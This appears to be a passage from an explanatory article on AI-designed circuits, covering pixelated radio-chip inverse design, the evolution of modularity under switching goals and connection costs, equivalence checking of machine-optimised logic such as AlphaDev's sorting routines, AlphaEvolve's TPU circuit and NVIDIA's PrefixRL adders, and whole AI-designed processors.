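For a later satellite, TDRS-C, the same researchers chose a more familiar template, a row of metal crosses along an axis, and let the algorithm set only the height, the spacing and the size of each cross. The best design met two specifications that NASA had expected would require two kinds of antenna, and laboratory measurements agreed well with the simulation. An evolved design can therefore have recognisable parts if its designers put them into the encoding.

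### From components to pixels

A radio chip contains transistors, which amplify signals, and metal structures, which carry signals between the transistors, split or filter those signals, and match impedances. Designers usually build these structures from elements with known functions, such as inductors and lengths of transmission line, and then adjust the dimensions. In *Deep Learning Enabled Design of RF/mmWave IC and Antennas*, Karahan, Zhou and colleagues describe teams that split a chip's design into many sub-tasks for different engineers.

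In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues published a different method in *Nature Communications*. They worked in Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton and at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Their method is a form of inverse design, which starts from the behaviour an engineer wants and searches for a shape that produces it. The shape is a grid of square pixels, each either metal or empty. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, an account of the paper, the grids ranged from 10 × 10 pixels on a square 200 micrometres wide to 25 × 25 pixels on a square 500 micrometres wide. The largest grid has 625 pixels, so it allows 2⁶²⁵ patterns, or about 10¹⁸⁸.

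A full electromagnetic simulation is far too slow to run on every candidate in such a search, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict its results. *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, by Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, gives the details for a closely related case, an antenna of 12 × 12 pixels with two ports (points where a circuit connects to the structure).

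They first simulated 300,000 patterns with a fast method and 128,000 with an accurate one, placing one port at random in the left half of the grid and the other in the right half. The simulations produced scattering parameters, or S-parameters, which measure how much of a signal fed into one port comes out at each port. S₂₁ is the transmission from port 1 to port 2, while S₁₁ and S₂₂ are the reflections at ports 1 and 2.

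The network was convolutional, a type common in image recognition. It received the pattern as a picture and learned to predict the strengths of S₁₁, S₂₂ and S₂₁ at 81 frequencies from 20 to 40 GHz, 243 numbers in all. The researchers trained it first on the fast simulations and then on the accurate ones, and checked its predictions against simulations of patterns it had not seen.

An evolutionary algorithm then used the network in place of the simulator. The network could predict the behaviour of about 4,000 patterns in less than a second, so 100 generations took about two minutes. In one example the algorithm produced an antenna matched at both 28.3 and 30.3 GHz, with its two ports isolated from each other.

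The same kind of search produced the chip designs in the 2024 paper. It started from 4,000 random patterns, used tournaments to select those whose predicted behaviour was closest to the target, and varied the winners. A structure 300 micrometres wide took about six minutes to design, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

### What stayed conventional

MathWorks, whose software the group used, reports in *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?* that a commercial foundry made the chips in a standard 90-nanometre process. The chips included separate metal structures and a complete amplifier. Those the researchers tested performed much as the network had predicted.

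In an earlier amplifier from the group, Liu, Karahan and Sengupta limited inverse design to the output matching network, the metal that passes power from the last transistors to the load. The transistors still did the amplifying. The chip delivered 47 to 89 milliwatts at full power, with an efficiency of 16 to 24.7%, over a band from 30 to 94 GHz. They reported that this band was wider than that of any comparable silicon amplifier with a peak efficiency above 20%. They also sent data through the chip at several gigabits per second on three bands at once.

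The pixelated metal is therefore indivisible internally but is still a module in the larger design. Unlike the parts of Thompson's circuit, it has an interface, its ports, so a designer can replace it with any other structure that has the same S-parameters and fits the space. Many such structures exist. Saha, Newell and colleagues (2026) stress in *K-TRAIL* that very different layouts can have nearly identical responses.

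The group's later work automates the conventional side as well. *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs* (Zhou, Karahan and colleagues, 2025) presents amplifiers for frequencies between 30 and 120 GHz. A program trained by trial and error selects the circuit's arrangement and component values, and inverse design supplies the metal that connects them. The circuit and the metal remain separate parts, although people no longer design either by hand. In August 2025, Princeton University announced a grant of nearly $10 million for Sengupta to lead the development of such tools with other universities and companies (*Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*).

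By 2026 the group was also using diffusion models, networks that turn random noise into a layout step by step. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, summarises an article by Sengupta reporting that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The trade magazine Electronics For You makes the more modest claim that the fabricated circuits matched, and sometimes outperformed, the work of experienced engineers.

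Other researchers have moved the boundary around the AI-designed part in both directions. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes two working amplifiers in which only the combiner is pixelated. The combiner is a three-port structure that joins the outputs of two transistors and must present them with the right impedances in two operating states. *Inverse Design of Multilayered Pixelated mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports algorithms that lay out the whole core of an amplifier, including the transistors, in a few days. An engineer who receives one of these layouts has no internal port at which to check the metal separately from the transistors.

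### "Humans cannot really understand them"

The chips became widely known through Sengupta's remark, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." As MathWorks quotes it, Sengupta was speaking of "structures that are complex and look random shaped" and that perform well when connected with circuits. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* quoted only the first half of the remark in its headline and applied it to entire chips.

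The remark is plausible as a statement about function, since nobody can point to a group of pixels and call it the inductor, as one could in a conventional matching network. But it was an expert's passing judgement, not the result of an experiment in which engineers tried to explain the layouts.

The structures follow known physics. A simulator can calculate the fields and currents anywhere in the metal, and the finished chips behaved much as predicted. Thompson and Layzell, by contrast, could not identify a physical effect in the tone circuit. Live Science notes that even human designs in this field are often so complex that nobody fully understands what happens inside them.

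Good performance may not require giving up readable parts, either. Many layouts produce nearly the same response, so some may be much easier to interpret than others, and Saha and colleagues say designers should consider interpretability when choosing among them. The Princeton search scored only the response, so it gave no preference to readable layouts.

Sengupta also said that the method had pitfalls that human designers still had to correct. Live Science adds that many of the generated designs did not work. An engineer can reject the faulty ones without understanding them if the tests at the terminals are good enough.

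### How far a check at the terminals reaches

For a piece of metal, this check is unusually powerful, because metal responds linearly at ordinary signal levels. If two signals enter together, the output is the sum of what each would have produced alone. At any one frequency, the whole behaviour at the ports is therefore

b = S a

where a lists the waves entering the ports, b lists the waves leaving them, and S is the table of S-parameters. A structure with two ports needs only four numbers per frequency, or three if it transmits equally in both directions, as ordinary metal does. Once engineers have measured them, they can calculate the response to every combination of signals at that frequency. Tests of a program provide nothing like this, since a correct answer for one input guarantees nothing about the next. For digital logic, that takes a proof.

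The result holds only at the frequencies someone has checked. In the antenna study, the network made predictions at 81 frequencies from 20 to 40 GHz, spaced 0.25 GHz apart, so a narrow resonance could fall between two of them. Behavior outside that range matters when the metal is connected to transistors, which may amplify well beyond the intended band and can start to oscillate if the metal presents the wrong impedance at those frequencies.

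Karahan and colleagues cut off all values below −20 decibels in the network's training data, so the network could not distinguish good isolation between two ports from excellent isolation. A designer who needs to know the difference has to use a full simulation or a measurement.

An amplifier as a whole is not linear, so its S-parameters describe it only for weak signals. Liu and colleagues had to measure output power and efficiency separately and test the chip with realistic data signals. Metal can also affect neighbouring circuits through electromagnetic fields that bypass its declared ports, much like the hidden interactions in the tone circuit. Measuring a structure alone on a test chip would miss this effect, which is one reason to test antennas on a mock-up of the satellite.

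Small errors in shape can matter a great deal. Saha and colleagues added a single metal pixel to one layout, and its transmission changed substantially. Predictive networks are weak at exactly this, because they tend to smooth over sharp differences between similar patterns, and a search can end up exploiting their errors. Saha's team therefore put the full simulator back into the design process. A diffusion model generates a group of candidate layouts, and the simulator calculates the response of each. From the way layouts and responses vary together across the group, the program estimates which changes would reduce the error, and moves each layout by

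ρ K (y − z)

where y is the target response, z is the layout's simulated response, K is the estimated link from responses to layouts, and ρ sets the size of the step. The simulator also has the last word on the finished design.

Even a thorough check of this kind can establish that a structure has failed without showing why. If a finished chip misses its target, an engineer can compare the measured curve with the simulated one and look for a manufacturing fault that explains the difference. Simulating the removal of each pixel in a 25 × 25 grid takes up to 625 runs, and simulating the removal of every pair takes up to 195,000 more. Even after finding the fault, the engineer may have to search for a new pattern, because no component of the old one can be adjusted without affecting the rest. This may be acceptable for a cheap structure with known ports and a fixed range of use, but it is less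 acceptable for a device that nobody can reach after launch, or one that will have to work in conditions its designers did not foresee.

AI can design radio circuits from familiar parts. In *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026), a coding agent running the language model Claude Opus 4.8 used standard chip-design software to design a transmitter for 240 to 251 GHz. The agent worked semi-autonomously and designed an oscillator, power drivers, a frequency doubler, an antenna and the matching networks between them. In simulation the transmitter delivered between 3 and 4 milliwatts. An engineer would know the intended job of each block, so if a finished chip delivered less power, they could simulate or measure the blocks one at a time to look for the cause.

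## Making evolution produce modules

The TDRS-C antenna had recognisable parts because its designers wrote them into the encoding. Other researchers leave the encoding free to produce tangled designs, as Thompson did, but change the conditions of the search so that designs with separate parts do better. Most of the evidence concerns two such changes: switching repeatedly between related goals and penalising designs for their connections.

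### Measuring modularity

To compare results, these researchers treat a circuit or a neural network as a set of nodes joined by edges, and calculate a score called Q. For a given division of the nodes into modules,

Q = Σ [ e/m − (d/2m)² ]

where the sum runs over the modules and m is the number of edges in the whole network. For each module, e is the number of edges with both ends inside it, and d is the number of edge ends attached to its nodes. The term e/m is therefore the share of all edges that stay inside the module. The term (d/2m)² is the share that would land there by chance if someone cut every edge in half and rejoined the halves at random.

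Two triangles joined by a single edge form a network with 7 edges and 14 edge ends, 7 in each triangle. If each triangle is a module, it has 3 edges inside it, and Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Putting all six nodes into one module gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. If every node is connected to every other, the network has 15 edges, and splitting it into two triangles gives Q = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 it gets as a single module.

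A network's score is the highest Q that any division of it gives. Finding the best division is impractical for large networks, so programs approximate it. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) used a program that splits the network in two and keeps splitting the pieces until Q stops rising.

Two weaknesses of Q matter for the experiments. Networks with few edges tend to score higher regardless of their function, so some studies rescale Q against random networks, and their values can't be compared directly with plain Q. Q also counts connections without measuring what passes along them. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Project Intro: Selection Theorems for Modularity*, point out that two connections can carry signals that always cancel out. Q can also miss a real influence, such as that of the unconnected grey cells in Thompson's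 tone circuit.

### Goals that switch

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, which made switching goals the leading explanation for modules in evolution. They evolved circuits of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and from which any logic function can be built. A circuit's fitness was the fraction of input combinations for which it gave the right answer. Two of the goals were

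G₁ = (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

G₂ = (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. An engineer would build one part for each XOR and a small third part to combine them.

Evolution under a single fixed goal did not produce modules. *Facilitated Variation*, a later study from Alon's group, found the same result in circuits, even though their goal divided neatly into two XORs and an OR.

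A related experiment suggests that evolution can produce tangled circuits because keeping the parts separate takes more gates. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, the goal was (x EQ y) AND (w EQ z), where EQ is true when its inputs match. Evolution found a tangled circuit of 11 gates, and no smaller circuit works. The textbook design, which keeps the parts separate, needs 12 gates, with five NAND gates for each EQ and two for the AND.

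Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations. G₁ and G₂ give different answers whenever exactly one of the XORs is true, so a perfect circuit for G₁ gets only 8 of the 16 input combinations right when the goal changes to G₂. If the circuit has separate XOR parts, only the part that combines them needs to change. Under these conditions the circuits did evolve modules that matched the shared sub-goals. John Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* adds that they reached a given level of performance much faster than circuits with a fixed goal.

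Goals can vary between populations instead of over time. The extinctions study also produced modular circuits by giving neighbouring populations different but related goals, with some migration between them and occasional local extinctions.

### Why switching should help, and when it doesn't

*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) studies the effect in a model simple enough to solve with algebra. An even simpler example shows how changing conditions can remove a connection. Suppose a design computes a × p + b × q from inputs p and q, and evolution sets a and b. At first both inputs are always 1 and the target is 1. Any a and b that add up to 1 will work, including 0.3 and 0.7, so the output may depend on both inputs. Then q changes to −1, while p and the target stay at 1. Now a − b must equal 1. The only setting that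 works in both conditions is a = 1 and b = 0, which removes the connection to q.

No single circuit works for both goals when they are like G₁ and G₂, so the argument depends on how much must change each time the goal switches. McDougall and colleagues frame this as the size of the search. If the part that must change holds a tenth of a network's adjustable numbers, the optimizer has a tenth as many to search through.

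But when they tried to reproduce the neural-network half of the 2005 study, the networks came out tangled under both fixed and switching goals. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and the method of choosing parents made no difference. They used a simpler method of choosing parents than the original study did, so the attempt was not an exact copy, and they had not yet tried the logic circuits.

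They suggested that repeated switching between the same two goals might favour a tangled network over a modular one. Some tangled network may need even fewer changes than a modular one to get from "and" to "or", and evolution could find it over thousands of switches. They proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set with the same sub-goals, so that no network could become specialised for a particular switch. They had not tested the idea, and admitted that their search might simply be unable to find modular networks.

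Other teams have had mixed results. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson obtained modules by switching goals on the same task in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), but the effect was strong only at some rates of switching. Ellefsen and colleagues cite several kinds of network in which the effect did not appear. A simulation of gene networks in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated between target patterns, and modularity did not increase under any combination of settings. Those targets did not share sub-goals as G₁ and G₂ do, but a variant that alternated only half of the pattern also produced no modules.

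Whether evolution produces modules can depend on how mutations change the strength of connections. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* found that modular goals produced modules if mutations multiplied each strength by a random number, but not if they added a random number to it. If a connection has a strength of 0.01, multiplying it by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 leaves it close to zero, while adding a number between −0.5 and 0.5 usually makes it strong again. Additive mutations therefore keep restoring connections that evolution has almost removed.

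Switching goals can therefore produce modules, but an engineer could not rely on it without tuning the rate of change and the mutation rule. The engineer would also need to know the sub-goals in advance to write a set of goals that share them.

### Charging for connections

Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed and changed how they scored the networks. Their task, which they took from Kashtan and Alon, uses a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as objects, and the network must detect whether both sides contain an object. Its performance is the percentage of all 256 possible images that it classifies correctly. The encoding allowed networks of up to 23 nodes, including the eight inputs.

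Selection was based on performance alone in one condition, and on both performance and low connection cost in the other. Connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, after a program had placed the nodes to minimise that sum. Performance carried more weight because the algorithm counted cost in only a quarter of its comparisons between networks. In those comparisons, it preferred a network only if it was at least as good as the other on both measures and better on one. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations with 1,000 networks.

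| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median performance | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a node that solves each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The cost condition produced networks about as modular as switching goals did at its best, and combining the two raised modularity further. Surprisingly, performance improved too. A restriction cannot improve the best possible design, but this one improved the search. Clune and colleagues used another algorithm to look for good networks at every combination of cost and modularity, and found perfect ones at almost every one, including many that were high-cost and tangled. Selection on performance alone did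 not push evolution out of the tangled region, where it often got stuck just short of perfect performance. Adding the cost pushed it towards low-cost networks, and the lowest-cost perfect networks were highly modular.

The adaptation figures cover only networks that had already solved the first task perfectly, which were about three times as common in the cost condition. The cost still applied after the goal changed, and the networks evolved under it had fewer connections to adjust. The experiment therefore shows that evolving with a cost makes adaptation faster, but not how much of the gain comes from having modules.

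In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) came closer to separating the causes. They found that a connection cost also produced modules within modules, as in Simon's watches. Without the cost, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was. Hierarchy helped networks adapt even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

Ellefsen and colleagues tested whether modules help a network that must learn during its lifetime. Each simulated animal met four foods in summer and four in winter, half of them poisonous, and had to learn which ones to eat. The seasons alternated for three years, so an animal that forgot the summer foods every winter had to risk poison again. With a penalty on connections, evolution produced more modular networks, which learned faster and forgot less. In these networks, the circuitry that handled reward and punishment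 also tended to be separate from the rest.

### Ruling out other causes

Clune and colleagues ran further experiments to find out which of a connection cost's several effects mattered. To test whether any second objective would help by keeping the population varied, they replaced the cost with a random number assigned to each network and selected for higher numbers. The benefit disappeared. They also tested whether modules follow automatically when mutations delete more connections than they add. Making deletions ten times as likely as additions produced neither sparser nor more modular networks, because selection still kept the connections.

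The penalty on connection length does not seem to have worked just by grouping neighbouring pixels, even though the pixels on each side are next to each other. The modularity score, Q, was still 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs, and penalizing the number of connections worked about as well as penalizing their length.

The penalty has to apply to connections. The tangled 11-gate circuit was already the smallest possible for its goal, so it would have scored better than the modular version under a penalty on the number of gates. When designers add a term to the score, as developers do when they reward a coding agent for code quality, they may get a structure they didn't want if the term measures something slightly different from what they intended.

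Whether evolution produces modules also depends on whether it can reach modular designs by small steps. Tosh and McNally (2015), in *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size*, compared fixed designs and found that small modular networks did worse than one of two non-modular designs, but large ones usually did at least as well as both. Tosh (2016), in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, then let the connections of large networks evolve without penalizing connections. Every run that changed connections one at a time ended in a non-modular design, even when lost connections could never return. A better modular design existed, but reaching it required passing through worse designs.

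Tosh got around this by training a small network, duplicating it with everything it had learned, giving the copy its own inputs, and repeating the process until there were 16 modules. Performance held up well enough for the method to look viable, and biologists have long known that genes duplicate in a similar way. But copying supplies the modules ready-made, so evolution doesn't have to produce them.

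None of this settles why living things have modules. Clune and colleagues expect several causes to act together. They suggest that connection costs could produce the first modules, and selection for adaptability could then favour more. The case for connection costs is strongest for brains, where several studies suggest that evolution has kept the total length of wiring short. It is weaker for gene networks, which have no wires, and the researchers could only suggest what a connection might cost there. They also cite a study in which bacteria from more changeable environments had more modular metabolic networks. This correlation fits the theory that switching goals produces modules, but it doesn't show that the changing environments caused the modularity.

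### From evolution to training

Most neural networks today learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every connection in the direction that reduces the error. A charge for connections fits easily into this method. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each artificial neuron a position in space and trained the network to minimise

prediction error + λ × Σ (length × strength)

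where the sum runs over all connections and λ sets how much they cost. Gradient descent cannot move a neuron to a better place, so a separate step swapped neurons whenever that shortened the connections. On small tasks, such as computing several formulas at once, the networks separated into parts that a person could see in a diagram. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied a program that searches for the connections behind a given behaviour, and reported that it worked faster and found sparser circuits in networks trained this way.

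In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of the connection strengths in language models to be exactly zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, they could then isolate a small group of connections and explain what each one did. But sparser models were less capable at a given size, and the researchers struggled to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections, far fewer than commercial language models have.

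### Do the modules match the ones people would choose?

When people had designed a task to be divisible, networks evolved with a penalty on connections often divided it as an engineer would. On the retina task, 56% of these networks separated left from right. On a task made of five independent XORs, nearly every run with the penalty produced a separate module for each XOR, while runs without it almost never did.

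The other 44% of the retina networks are a reason not to rely on Q, and so are the results from a version of the task in which the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. This version needs information from the whole retina, and a person would have no reason to divide it into left and right. The connection cost still raised Q well above its level in the control runs, though not as high as on the divisible task. A network can therefore form clusters that do not correspond to separate subtasks.

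*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* concludes that in trained networks, too, a moderate degree of separation in the wiring is not evidence that the parts do different things. Parts may specialise only when they share extremely few connections, because even a modest number can carry enough information for each part to perform some of the other's function.

Clune and colleagues say that modular networks are easier to understand. This is plausible, but they did not ask anyone to explain one. Anyone relying on a boundary between modules in such a network would have to test it, for example by changing only the pixels on the right and checking that nothing in the left module changes.

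## Machine-optimised logic proved equal to a reference

Testing a boundary between evolved modules covers only the cases that someone tries. But when an optimizer redesigns a block of digital logic whose correct behaviour engineers already know, they can keep the old block as a reference and have a computer prove that the new one gives the same output for every possible input.

Three AI systems redesigned small, well-understood blocks between 2022 and 2025: adders at NVIDIA, sorting routines at DeepMind, and part of the arithmetic hardware in a Google chip. Each team knew exactly what its block had to do, but they used different methods to ensure that the redesigned block did it.

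### How an equivalence check works

Suppose that a chip contains a block that computes the exclusive-or of two inputs as

R = (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

and an optimizer proposes to replace it with

M = (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The checker connects both circuits to the same inputs, a and b. It then feeds R and M into one more XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when they disagree. (If the block has many outputs, each pair gets its own XOR gate, and an OR gate combines the results.) Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. A satisfiability solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, then looks for an input that makes the miter output 1.

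Two inputs allow only four cases:

| a | b | R | M | Miter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A solver can reach the same result without listing the cases. Suppose R is 1 and M is 0. Because M is 0, a and b are equal, and because R is 1, they can't both be 1, so both are 0. But then a OR b is 0, which makes R 0, a contradiction. Now suppose R is 0 and M is 1. Because M is 1, exactly one input is 1, which makes R 1, another contradiction. No input can make the circuits differ, so they are equivalent. If the optimizer had produced a OR b instead, the solver would have returned the counterexample a = 1, b = 1, which an engineer could have used to trace the mistake.

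Larger blocks need this kind of reasoning. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of values that caused it and avoids that combination from then on. Checkers also look for points inside the two circuits that always carry the same value, prove those equal first, and use these results to help prove that the outputs are equal.

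Most chips also have registers, which store values between ticks of the clock. If the checker can pair each register in the old design with one in the new, it only needs to compare the logic between registers. Two designs that start in the same state and always move from equal states to equal states will agree at every tick.

### NVIDIA's adders

An adder has to work out which columns receive a carry, as in addition on paper. A column of two binary digits generates a carry if both are 1, and passes on a carry from its right if exactly one is 1. Neighbouring groups of columns combine in the same way. If g and p record whether a group generates or passes on a carry, then

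g = g₁ OR (p₁ AND g₀)

p = p₁ AND p₀

where the subscript 1 marks the left-hand group and 0 the right-hand one. This operation is associative, which means that the grouping doesn't affect the result, just as (2 + 3) + 4 equals 2 + (3 + 4). A designer can therefore arrange the operations in many ways. For four columns, a simple chain needs three operations, one after another. A tree needs four but finishes in two steps, so it is faster and larger. With 64 columns there are far too many arrangements to try.

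*PrefixRL* (2022) describes how NVIDIA trained a neural network to search for good parallel prefix circuits. The network edited a grid in which each square stands for a range of bit positions, and its environment allowed only legal arrangements. The researchers scored each design by running a synthesis tool, which converts a logical description into gates, and measuring the area and delay of the result. For the same delay, the best designs took up to 16.0% less area than existing ones at 32 bits and up to 30.2% less at 64 bits. The search did not optimise power consumption.

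The paper reports no equivalence check. The arrangements didn't need one, because associativity guarantees that every legal arrangement computes the right carries. A check would still be useful after a tool turns an arrangement into gates, since the tool could introduce a mistake.

NVIDIA's chip designers had to accept the results, and NVIDIA says that its Hopper graphics processor contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. The same design can appear many times on a chip, so this isn't a count of distinct designs. An engineer can say what each operation in one of these adders does, because it always computes the carries for a known group of columns. Explaining why a particular arrangement of operations came out small is harder, because its size depends partly on how the synthesis tool implemented it.

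### DeepMind's sorting routines

Large sorting programs repeatedly call short routines that sort three, four or five items, and experts had already made these routines very fast. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system called AlphaDev to write them in assembly language, the elementary instructions that a processor executes. AlphaDev added one instruction at a time and earned rewards for correct output and for short or fast programs. Its routine for three items used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and its routine for five items used 42 instead of 46. For four items, it matched the human version's 28.

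The researchers could test these routines completely because the routines only compare and move items, so their behaviour depends on the order of the inputs and not on their values. Three numbers can be in only 13 different orders, including ties, but six can be in 4,683. For larger routines, Mankowitz and colleagues therefore proved a version of the zero-one principle, under which it is enough to test every sequence of zeros and ones. There are only 64 of these for six items. The classical form of the principle applies to networks that compare two numbers and swap them if necessary. If such a network puts a larger number ahead of a smaller one, it will also put a 1 ahead of a 0 when every number at least as big as the larger one is replaced with 1 and the rest with 0, so the binary tests will catch the mistake.

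The team had no such guarantee for another routine, which decodes numbers in Google's format for exchanging data. AlphaDev's version was about three times as fast as the human one, but the reward for correctness was based on 80 test inputs, and a five-byte input can take about a trillion values.

The researchers could explain how AlphaDev had saved instructions. In the standard method for three items, A, B and C, the first step compares B with C and puts the smaller in B. The next part outputs the smallest of the three. AlphaDev's version outputs the smaller of A and B, which is the same number because B can no longer be larger than C.

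This shortcut is correct only inside the complete routine. A checker that compared the old and new fragments on their own could try A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1. The old fragment's first output would be 1 and the new one's would be 2. The complete routine never sends those values to the fragment, because its first step would already have swapped B and C. AlphaDev's shortcut depends on that first step, and it passed the tests because they compared only the complete routine's inputs and outputs.

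Mankowitz and colleagues also proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items. Their search covered about 10³² programs and took more than three days. The same search is infeasible for four items.

### Getting into the LLVM library

DeepMind wanted the routines included in the C++ sorting library of LLVM, a widely used open-source collection of compilers and libraries. Volunteers and employees of several companies maintain LLVM, so people outside DeepMind had to accept the code. The researchers translated the assembly programs into C++. For sorting five items, they chose a 43-instruction program over the shortest one because it translated into more efficient C++.

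Gelmi (2022) submitted the change, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, in January 2022 and told the reviewers that reinforcement learning had produced it. They mostly asked how the code fitted into the library. O'Dwyer, for example, suspected that it might needlessly copy the user's comparison function, and asked why an existing test hadn't caught this. In April Dionne, who approved the change, called it a "no-brainer" now that it applied only to a few kinds of comparison known to benefit. The reviewed version tested that each output was in order and contained the same items as the input. The second test rules out a routine that always returns an empty list. Klauser recorded the final commit on 8 April.

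The exhaustive tests had covered assembly programs, but the library received a C++ translation that each user's compiler would turn into assembly again. The maintainers therefore relied on review and ordinary tests. Sorting five items became up to 70% faster, and sorting more than 250,000 items became about 1.7% faster. Some sorts became slightly slower. For example, sorting 262,144 decimal numbers took 1.2% longer on one Intel processor.

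According to LLVM's change log, a maintainer simplified the code around the new routines in August 2024 but kept the routines. Volunteers could maintain the machine's work because they received it as short C++ functions with familiar names and purposes.

### Google's arithmetic circuit

Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip for training and running neural networks, and it mostly multiplies tables of numbers. In 2025, Google DeepMind described *AlphaEvolve*, a system that uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select which ones to keep. The company gave AlphaEvolve a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit from the TPU's multiplication unit, written in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. The aim was to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing its function.

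AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. Google did not publish the circuit, but a made-up example shows how a bit can be unnecessary. The largest product of two 8-bit numbers is 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits in 16 bits. If a circuit stores the product in 17 bits, the top bit is always 0, and an engineer can delete it along with any logic that handles it.

Google's TPU designers confirmed that the change was correct, and it went into the design of an upcoming chip. Google DeepMind (2025) said that such a proposal must pass "robust verification methods", without naming them. An equivalence check would suit the task, although multipliers are much harder for solvers to check than adders. The rewrite was easy to understand, and the white paper says that using Verilog helped engineers to trust it. It mattered less as an optimisation, because downstream synthesis tools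 had independently found the same saving.

On another task, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code for running a language model, in a form that people don't normally edit. The edits made the central calculation 32% faster. During the search, a program compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Random tests are quick enough to run on every candidate, so a team can save the more demanding check for the version it intends to use.

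By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in designing the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In the announcement, chief scientist Jeff Dean described a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. The remark suggests something less obvious than removing spare bits, but Dean didn't say what the circuit does or whether engineers can now explain it.

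### What equality leaves out

An equivalence check does not cover timing or power. Two circuits can compute the same function at different speeds. If a signal has to pass through too many gates, it may not settle before the next tick of the clock, and the chip will store a wrong value even though its logic is correct. Engineers use separate programs to add up the delays along each path and to estimate power. The check also does not cover physical effects outside the logic, such as those that let unconnected cells affect the behaviour of Thompson's circuit.

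A replacement circuit proved equal to a reference also keeps any of the reference's mistakes. If the old circuit treats every fourth year as a leap year, the checker will accept a replacement only if it also wrongly treats 1900 as one.

People often judge replacement software against a specification, which may leave some behaviour open. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) describes a broader change to the LLVM sorting function, which has never guaranteed the order of equal items. When Google changed the algorithm, tests failed across the company because other programs depended on the order the old one happened to produce. Both the old and new versions met the specification. To find the affected programs, engineers added a debugging mode that shuffles the items before sorting them. AlphaDev's routines couldn't cause this problem when sorting plain integers, because equal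 integers are indistinguishable.

### Why the old boundary mattered

An equivalence checker needs a mapping from the new circuit's inputs and outputs to those of the old one. NVIDIA's search could rearrange an adder freely because the adder still took in two numbers and returned their sum. If the search had also changed how the chip represented numbers, or delayed the answer by one clock tick, a simple comparison would have failed, and engineers would have had to work out how to adapt the neighbouring blocks.

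Keeping the boundary also limits the size of the proof. When a company replaces one adder with an equivalent one, it doesn't need to prove again that the rest of the chip's logic works. The inside of the adder may be as tangled as Thompson's circuit, provided that it behaves as ordinary clocked logic. However, the optimizer cannot use any improvement that requires the block to do a different job. AlphaDev's shortcut was one such improvement. It was valid only within the whole routine, so a team that had fixed the boundary around the fragment would have rejected it.

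### Whole chips without a reference

AI systems now design complete digital chips, which may have no earlier version to compare against. In August 2026, Architect Labs announced Redwood, a processor for running AI models on robots and other small devices. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. Redwood runs on an FPGA. The company projects that a version made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano. Peddie (2026) calls Redwood "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

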